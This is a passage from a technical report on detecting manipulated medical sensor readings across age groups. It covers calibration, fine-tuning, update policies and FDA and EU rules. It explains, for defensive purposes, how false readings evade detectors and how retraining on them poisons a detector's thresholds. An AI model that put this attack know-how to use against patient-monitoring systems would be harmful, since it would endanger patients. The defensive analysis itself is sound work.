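Calibrating on the age group alone made coverage worse in three of the four comparisons. In ADNI, only about 73 patients of all ages were available for each calibration, so the oldest group was small. With ten calibration patients, a band that extends to the largest error among them covers a new patient only 91% of the time on average (10 in 11), whatever the target coverage.

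The combined method reuses calibration data from several rounds, calibrates each group separately and never makes a group's band narrower than the pooled one. It reached the target every time, with bands 1.2 to 2.3 times as wide as a pooled band. Widening a band is equivalent to raising a detector's threshold, which lets more attacks through.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) proposes another remedy for small groups, which is to move their thresholds towards the pooled one. The fewer cases a group has, the further its threshold moves. This makes the threshold more stable, but when the groups really differ, the stability isn't worth the added error. If the pooled threshold were close to the older adults' 19.6 beats, moving the children's threshold halfway towards it would raise their false-alarm rate from 5% to about 27%.

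### Choosing the age bands

A single age band for children combines infants with teenagers, whose heart rates differ widely. Narrower bands fit better but need more patients. With 18 bands, one for each year of age from 0 to 17, a hospital would need at least 342 children to have 19 in each band, and at least 3,582 to have 199 in each.

Patients near an age boundary have a different problem. Suppose the hospital treats everyone under 18 as a child and uses the older adults' region for everyone else. A 17-year-old whose heart rate averages 75, with a standard deviation of 10, gets false alarms on 36% of normal readings, because many fall below the children's lower limit of 71.5. On the patient's eighteenth birthday, the false-alarm rate drops to 8%, although the patient's body has not changed.

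For patients near the boundary, the hospital could accept any reading that either detector accepts. That would stop most of the false alarms, but it would give those patients the pooled detector's wide range of accepted readings and its low recall.

The hospital can instead treat age as a continuous number. It standardises each reading using the chart's mean and standard deviation for the child's age in months or years, the detector scores the standardised readings, and one conformal threshold applies to all the children. The region of readings accepted as normal then changes gradually with age, and 199 children in total may be enough for calibration. The guarantee on false alarms would hold only on average across ages. Infants could have too many false alarms and teenagers too few, so the hospital should still check the false-alarm rate in several age bands.

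A model can also learn which patients should share calibration data. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, assign each patient to a mixture of learned groups instead of a single group. A 17-year-old could then draw partly on data from children and partly on data from adults. In tests on medical and other data, this reduced the differences in coverage between groups, generally without making predictions less precise. However, the method produces sets of possible diagnoses, and its formal guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. They also found that calibrating on each patient's nearest neighbours, a more obvious way to avoid boundaries between groups, gave unstable results.

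### Fine-tuning and domain adaptation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data from the new group. It assumes that much of what the model learned from older patients still applies. MAD-GAN and the LSTM autoencoder could be fine-tuned because they are neural networks. kNN has no learned weights to adjust, and adding children's readings to its stored data would only make it a pooled detector.

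In *Knowledge-Guided Cross-Modal Fusion for Adult-to-Pediatric ECG Transfer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many children's recordings it takes to adapt a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained the model on a database of over 800,000 mostly adult ECGs, then fine-tuned it to recognise 12 labels, such as "normal" or a thickened heart muscle, in children aged 0 to 14.

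| Children's examples per label | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.85 |
| Full training set | 0.92 |

Five or ten examples per label helped little, and most of the gain from a small dataset came between 10 and 50 examples per label. The "normal" label matters most for anomaly detection. Its AUROC was 0.46 without children's data, slightly worse than guessing, and rose to 0.80 with 50 examples per label and 0.90 with the full training set. The main comparison includes no model trained only on children, so we can't tell from it how much the adult ECGs contributed. The results also combine all ages from 0 to 14.

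Fine-tuning can make a model worse. Another model in the same comparison fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with 50 examples per label, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* reports that fine-tuning on 1% of the data from another hospital dataset raised the full model's AUROC for predicting admission to intensive care from 0.777 to 0.851. But a version that used only vital signs got worse at predicting septic shock, falling from 0.905 to 0.878. A hospital should therefore test the fine-tuned model on patients it has not seen, and keep the original for the older adults.

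Zghal and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to predict glucose readings in 12- to 17-year-olds. The first trained the model on other young patients and then on the target patient. The second trained it on adults before those same two steps. Starting with adults gave better predictions, with an average error of 19.6 mg/dL at 30 minutes, so adult data can help even when the target is a younger group. But this may not hold for younger children, because adult data transfers less easily to them than to teenagers, or for anomaly detectors, because the model predicts glucose and does not look for false readings.

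Domain adaptation aims to correct a detector without labels from the new age group. One method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains a model to convert readings into features from which a second network cannot distinguish adults from children. Another penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups' features. Both need unlabelled readings from children.

In the ECG study, models that started from these two methods had an AUROC of 0.49 without fine-tuning. However, they had received no unlabelled children's ECGs either, so this result does not show how well domain adaptation can work. After fine-tuning on 50 examples per label, DANN reached 0.82, the same as Liu and colleagues' more elaborate method.

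Matching the two groups is risky when one contains more attacks than the other. Suppose normal heart rates average 95 in children and 70 in older adults, and an attacker lowers a fifth of the children's readings to around 70. The children's average falls to 90, so software that matches the averages subtracts 20 beats from every child's reading instead of 25. The normal readings then average 75, when they should average 70. The false ones average 50, which makes them easier to catch than they were before the correction. A more flexible method, however, could make the false readings look normal.

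### Separate detectors and the worst-off group

With enough data, a hospital can train a separate detector for each age group. In the heart-rate example, this gives the same two regions as age standardisation. Separate detectors have an advantage when age also changes the daily pattern of readings or the relation between signals, because each can learn its own group's patterns.

A model trained only on children can work well. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* describes the pediatric Calculated Assessment of Risk and Triage (pCART), which uses age, vital signs and laboratory results to predict transfers to intensive care up to 12 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.84. Because pCART takes age as an input, it doesn't need a separate model for each year of age. That AUROC does not show whether a model trained on adults and children together would do worse. In the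 sleep-stage tests, the model trained only on older people was less accurate than the one trained on everybody.

The main drawback is that each detector learns from fewer patients, and selective training reduces the number further. *ROAST* selected about 7% of the patients in MIMIC. If it selected the same share of 200 children, the children's detector would learn from only 14. The profiler would also have to run separately in each group, since it might otherwise sort patients by age.

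Worst-group training keeps one model but changes what it optimises. Ordinary pooled training minimises the average error over all patients,

Σ P(g) × error(g)

where P(g) is the share of age group g. If children are 5% of the patients, cutting the older adults' error by one point is worth as much as cutting the children's by 19 points. Worst-group training instead minimises the largest error(g), so the model cannot neglect a small group.

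This helps only if the model has the information to treat the groups differently. Without age as an input, a region from 53.6 to 114.7 gives both groups in the example a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it misses 93% of the attacks that raise older adults' readings and 91% of those that lower children's. With age as an input, the same training could make the model fit the children's readings too, though it might also memorise the few children in the data.

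Protecting the group that is hardest to predict can make a model less useful for everyone else. Zhong, Tai and colleagues found that several methods designed to protect that group made predictions much less precise. Their evidence comes from calibration rather than training, but a detector would face a similar trade-off if it had to accept more unusual readings from all patients to avoid false alarms in one group.

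### Detectors fitted to one patient

A detector that uses each patient's own average can have a much narrower region. Suppose the children's averages vary with a standard deviation of 9.6 beats, and each child's readings vary around that child's average with a standard deviation of 7.2. Together these give the overall standard deviation of 12. A personal region then extends 14.1 beats either side of the child's average, and the detector misses about 6% of attacks that lower the readings by 25 beats, compared with 45% for the age-standardised detector. The personal detector also avoids the boundary problem because it has no age bands.

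This method requires a learning period for every patient. In the glucose study, Zghal and colleagues found that up to ten days of data from one young person were too few to train a neural network from scratch, so they trained it on other patients first. A hospital could also train a detector on other patients first, or it could estimate only the average from the patient's data and take the spread from the age group. If that average is wrong by one standard deviation of the patient's own readings, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 17%.

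Personal detectors also react to real changes in health. Woldaregay (2021), in *EDMON*, fitted detectors to individual people with type 1 diabetes to recognise infections from their glucose, insulin and carbohydrate records. Infections caused long periods of high glucose even though people took more insulin and ate less carbohydrate. Methods trained on a person's normal data, including a one-class SVM, did better than methods that looked for unusual points without such training, and the amount of data affected the results. A detector of manipulated readings would raise false alarms during an infection, rejecting genuine high readings when the patient needs advice about insulin.

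A detector can avoid some of these false alarms if it includes a model of the body. In *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor* (2022), Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues use such a model to predict each reading from insulin doses and meals. Their detector flags a reading that is too far from the prediction. Patients often misjudge how much they have eaten, so the detector temporarily raises its threshold after a meal by the largest error it expects this to cause. In principle, a developer could fit the model's parameters, such as insulin sensitivity, to a child.

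Simulations supported the design, but the wider limit lets larger attacks go undetected. If the normal limit is 20 mg/dL and a misjudged meal could add 30, the detector accepts differences of up to 50 after a meal. An attacker who adds 40 mg/dL then would usually go unnoticed.

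## Updating a detector safely as patients change

A detector may become less accurate as its patients recover, grow older or start new treatments. The recovering patient in the earlier example had a mean resting heart rate of 85 beats per minute while ill and 70 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 10 in both periods. A personal detector fitted during the illness accepts readings from 65.4 to 104.6. After the recovery, it flags about 32% of the patient's normal readings, or 93 a day instead of 14. It also misses about 68% of attacks that raise the readings to around 100, whereas a refitted detector would miss 15%.

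Elnawawy and colleagues expect recovering patients to move from high to low risk, but the scoring in *ROAST* can move them the other way. If a patient's heart rate is 85 during an illness and 70 after it, and the false reading is 130 both times, their score rises from 4.52 × (130 − 85)², or 9,153, to 4.52 × (130 − 70)², or 16,272. The patient is healthier but is scored as more vulnerable, and a new round of profiling might remove them from the training data.

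Changes in treatment and age are easier to anticipate. A drug that slows the heart can change the readings within hours, but the hospital knows when the patient started taking it and can refit the detector soon afterwards. The detector may not need refitting as the patient grows older if the software standardises each reading by the patient's current age, which for infants has to be updated every few weeks.

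### How hospital models age

Hospital models can keep ranking patients well for years while their alarms become less useful. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested how models trained on older hospital records performed in later years without updates. The records came from adults at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. Each hospital had separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury.

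The AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models. The sepsis models show why that is not enough.

| Sepsis model | Community hospital, 2018 | Community hospital, 2021 | Heart centre, 2019 | Heart centre, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.66% | 3.70% | 3.89% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.86% | 17.17% | 12.82% | 12.79% |
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.974 | 0.984 |

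At the community hospital, the model raised 45% more alerts for the same share of sepsis cases. The increase began before the COVID-19 pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the likely cause is that staff recorded more observations per patient, so the records may have changed more than the patients did. But the heart centre's records also grew longer without a change in its alert rate.

They conclude that the models remained as useful as before, based on a measure called net benefit:

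net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false ones, N the number of patients and t the risk at which the model raises an alert. The community hospital's threshold for sepsis was 2.67%, so each false alert counts 0.027 times as much as a correct one. Five extra false alerts per 100 patients, roughly the increase at this hospital, count as much as one missed case in about 730 patients. That weighting may be reasonable if a false alert takes a nurse a few minutes to check. It would be too lenient for an anomaly detector whose false alerts withhold genuine readings from the model that recommends insulin.

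Other models have deteriorated more over time. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a sepsis model that a hospital switched off after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. Brosten's diabetes models also lost recall within a few years.

There is less evidence on what an update achieves. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model when its predicted risks no longer match the actual ones, and retraining it only when its ranking or usefulness has declined, but they tested neither remedy on the later data. Staff at the heart centre recorded fewer cases of delirium before 2017, probably because they recognised fewer, so the researchers left out those records. Retraining on every available record can therefore bring old mistakes back into a model.

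None of these results is broken down by age, and none concerns a detector of manipulated readings.

### Three update policies

A hospital can leave the detector as it is, update it on a schedule or let it learn continuously.

| Policy | Delay before the detector fits a changed patient | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | Unlimited | None for updates | Errors grow as patients change |
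| Update on a schedule | Half the interval on average, plus the time the update takes | Computing and checks at each update | Errors last until the next update |
| Learn continuously | Hours or days | Constant computing and supervision | The detector learns from manipulated readings |

With updates every three months, a patient who recovers suddenly on a random date waits an average of about 45 days for the next one. The patient in the example would get about 3,500 extra false alarms in that time. Monthly updates would reduce this to about 1,200. A drift test or a recorded change of treatment can also trigger an update before the scheduled date.

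Elnawawy and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between static and dynamic defences. Dynamic defences can adapt, unlike static ones, but they are less accurate on genuine data. They also need more computing while the system is in use, which the researchers consider unsuitable when a decision is urgent. That objection is weaker for a detector that learns overnight, because each new reading would still pass through a model that has already been trained.

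Another option is to choose inputs that need fewer updates. Michel and Parrend (2025), in *t-robust spaces with dynamic graphs metrics for mitigating concept drift*, propose this for detecting attacks on computer networks, where frequent retraining takes substantial resources and attackers keep changing their methods. They look for inputs whose distribution changes little over time and that help identify attacks. Both conditions are necessary, since a patient's blood type never changes but cannot reveal a false glucose reading. Age-standardised vital signs are a candidate.

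### What it costs to repeat the profiling

Some parts of the system need updating more often than others. Recalculating a threshold takes little computing. In *ROAST*, training a one-class SVM on the selected patients took between 28 seconds and 70 minutes. Profiling is usually the slowest part because the software has to simulate the attack on every patient again.

| | OhioT1DM | MIMIC | PhysioNet CinC |
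|---|---|---|---|
| Attack simulation, one patient | 1,525.64 seconds | 2.44 seconds | 0.881 seconds |
| Attack simulation, 100 patients | 42 hours | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Attack simulation, whole dataset | 5.1 hours | 8.8 hours | 9.9 hours |
| Clustering, whole dataset | 0.6 seconds | 1.9 hours | 30.6 hours |

Elnawawy and colleagues measured the times per patient. The other rows show those times multiplied by the number of patients, although in practice clustering time depends on how many patients the software compares. Calculating the risk scores takes less than a thousandth of a second per patient.

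They attribute the large difference in simulation time to the prediction models. The glucose model forecasts a series of future values, while the models for death and sepsis make simpler, single-step predictions. The length of the records probably matters too. If the simulation covers a glucose patient's roughly 10,000 training readings, each takes about 0.15 seconds. A two-day intensive care stay with hourly readings has only 48, which would take about 0.018 seconds each. The glucose simulation would then be about eight times as slow per reading, compared with 1,732 times as slow overall.

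At 0.15 seconds per reading, a workstation like the one in the study could continuously profile nearly 2,000 patients whose glucose readings arrive every five minutes, simulating the attack on each new reading. It would have to repeat the simulation on old readings only if the prediction model or the attack changed. Profiling patients on several computers at once would also save time, because the simulation for one patient does not depend on the others.

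Clustering is harder to divide up because it compares patients with each other. Doubling the number of patients roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. In Elnawawy and colleagues' own timings on PhysioNet CinC, clustering took three times as long as attack simulation, although they write that attack simulation accounts for most of an update's computing time.

Selective training also saves less time once profiling is included. On OhioT1DM, selection shortens each training run of MAD-GAN by about 22 minutes, but profiling the twelve patients takes 5.1 hours. The operator would have to train the detector 14 times on the same risk profiles to recover that time. On MIMIC, profiling takes about 10.7 hours, and selection saves 5.4 hours per training run of the one-class SVM. In all three datasets, an operator who repeats the profiling before every update of one detector spends more computing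 time on profiling than selection saves, so the remaining reason to use selection is higher recall.

Elnawawy and colleagues recommend scheduling profile updates as maintenance, and they plan to build a profiler that learns continuously.

### When a detector learns from an attack

A static detector may be wrong about new patients, but an attacker cannot change it by sending false readings. If a detector learns from incoming data, false readings meant to mislead the predictor can enter the training data, so an evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack as well.

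Suppose an attacker falsifies 5% of the older adults' heart rates, raising them to around 100 beats per minute. The hospital then refits the detector on all the readings, including the falsified ones, so that the middle 95% count as normal. The upper limit rises from 89.6 to about 100.5 beats per minute, and the detector misses about 52% of the falsified readings instead of 15%. Its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to below 3%, so staff who check only false alarms would think the update had worked.

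Learning only from readings that the detector accepted does not solve the problem. Some false readings still get through, and the detector never trains on the genuine readings it rejected. If it leaves out the most unusual 5% of its training readings at every update, its normal region keeps shrinking. The first region holds 95% of normal readings, the second holds 95% of those, and after twelve monthly updates the region holds 0.95¹³, or about 51%. The detector would then flag nearly half of all normal readings, even with no change in the patients and no attack.

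#### Verified data

The detector should therefore learn from readings that someone has confirmed independently, for example with a finger-prick test on a separate meter. Staff should choose which readings to check at random from both accepted and flagged ones. If they check only flagged readings, they never find the attacks that the detector missed.

Checking readings with finger-prick tests is practical for updating a threshold, which may need only one reading from each of about 200 patients. It is harder for MAD-GAN, which scores an hour of glucose data at a time, because each test confirms only one of the hour's twelve readings. If the sensor keeps its own record, staff could compare it with what the server received. This would reveal changes made after a reading left the sensor, but not a fault in the sensor itself.

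The risk profiler needs verified data too. Any false readings already in a patient's stored data change that patient's risk score and may cause the profiler to select the wrong patients.

#### Limits on the size of an update

A hospital can cap how far one update may move the detector's normal region. A cap of 5 beats per minute would have stopped the update that raised the upper limit by 10.9. Small changes in the same direction add up, so a second cap should apply to how far the region has moved in total from the last version that staff reviewed.

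Such a limit would also block some correct updates. After the recovery in the first example, the patient's upper heart-rate limit should fall by 15 beats per minute. A blocked update should therefore go to a person for review instead of being discarded.

#### A fixed test set for each age group

Before replacing a detector with a new version, the hospital can run both on stored readings that are never used for training. These should include verified normal readings and simulated attacks for each age group, because an overall average can hide a failure in a small group. For example, if children account for 5% of the attacked readings and the detector's recall for them falls from 55% to 10%, overall recall falls by only about 2 points.

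With 200 attacked readings from different patients in an age group, a recall of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 points. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large drop in recall but not a slight one.

The test set will become outdated. If a ward gets new sensors, a detector that fits them may do worse on the test set's readings from the old ones. The hospital should add a recent, verified test set to cover such changes and keep the old one, since false readings that arrive later cannot affect it.

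#### Rollback

Staff may discover an attack weeks after the detector learned from the false readings. To undo the damage, they need the earlier detector with its thresholds and risk profiles, and a record of which readings went into each version. They also have to remove the false readings from the stored data, or the detector will learn from them again at the next update.

Rollback is only a temporary repair, because the earlier version may fit recovered patients poorly. It is still better than switching the system off, as the hospital with the failing sepsis model had to do.

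Elnawawy and colleagues have not tested these safeguards, because their detectors do not learn while in use. An attacker who knew how a detector learned would be especially hard to stop, so a hospital should not rely on just one of the four safeguards.

### Rules for changing a medical model

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes to a device in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. The manufacturer submits a plan for the changes with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

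A plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes and the performance they should achieve, the methods the manufacturer will use to make and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance includes data management, retraining and performance evaluation in the second part. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, adds that this part must specify what triggers retraining and what results a new version has to achieve.

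A plan for an anomaly detector might require the manufacturer to recalculate the children's threshold every three months from at least 199 verified readings, each from a different child. It might let the manufacturer release the new threshold only if recall falls by no more than a stated amount in any age group. Scheduled updates like these fit the requirement for specific changes more easily than open-ended learning does.

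Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a plan written for adults covers use in children.

The expectations about testing by age are less definite. In January 2025, the FDA published a separate draft on managing AI devices throughout their use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that the FDA expects developers to test performance across representative populations and to monitor for drift after release. A representative population should include the ages of the intended patients, but this alone does not require a manufacturer to publish recall and false-alarm rates for each age group. The FDA lists the final version of the draft among its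 lower-priority topics for planning.

The European Union has postponed its main requirements for medical AI, partly because technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. Those for standalone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

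The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A detector that keeps false glucose readings from influencing an insulin dose seems to qualify, while software that only makes a device more convenient does not. The European Commission may limit the duties that the AI Act adds where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

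The regulation could discourage updates to older systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes substantially, and the regulation does not define a substantial change. A manufacturer that sells a static detector before August 2028 might therefore avoid the new requirements by never retraining it for younger patients, although medical device law would still apply.
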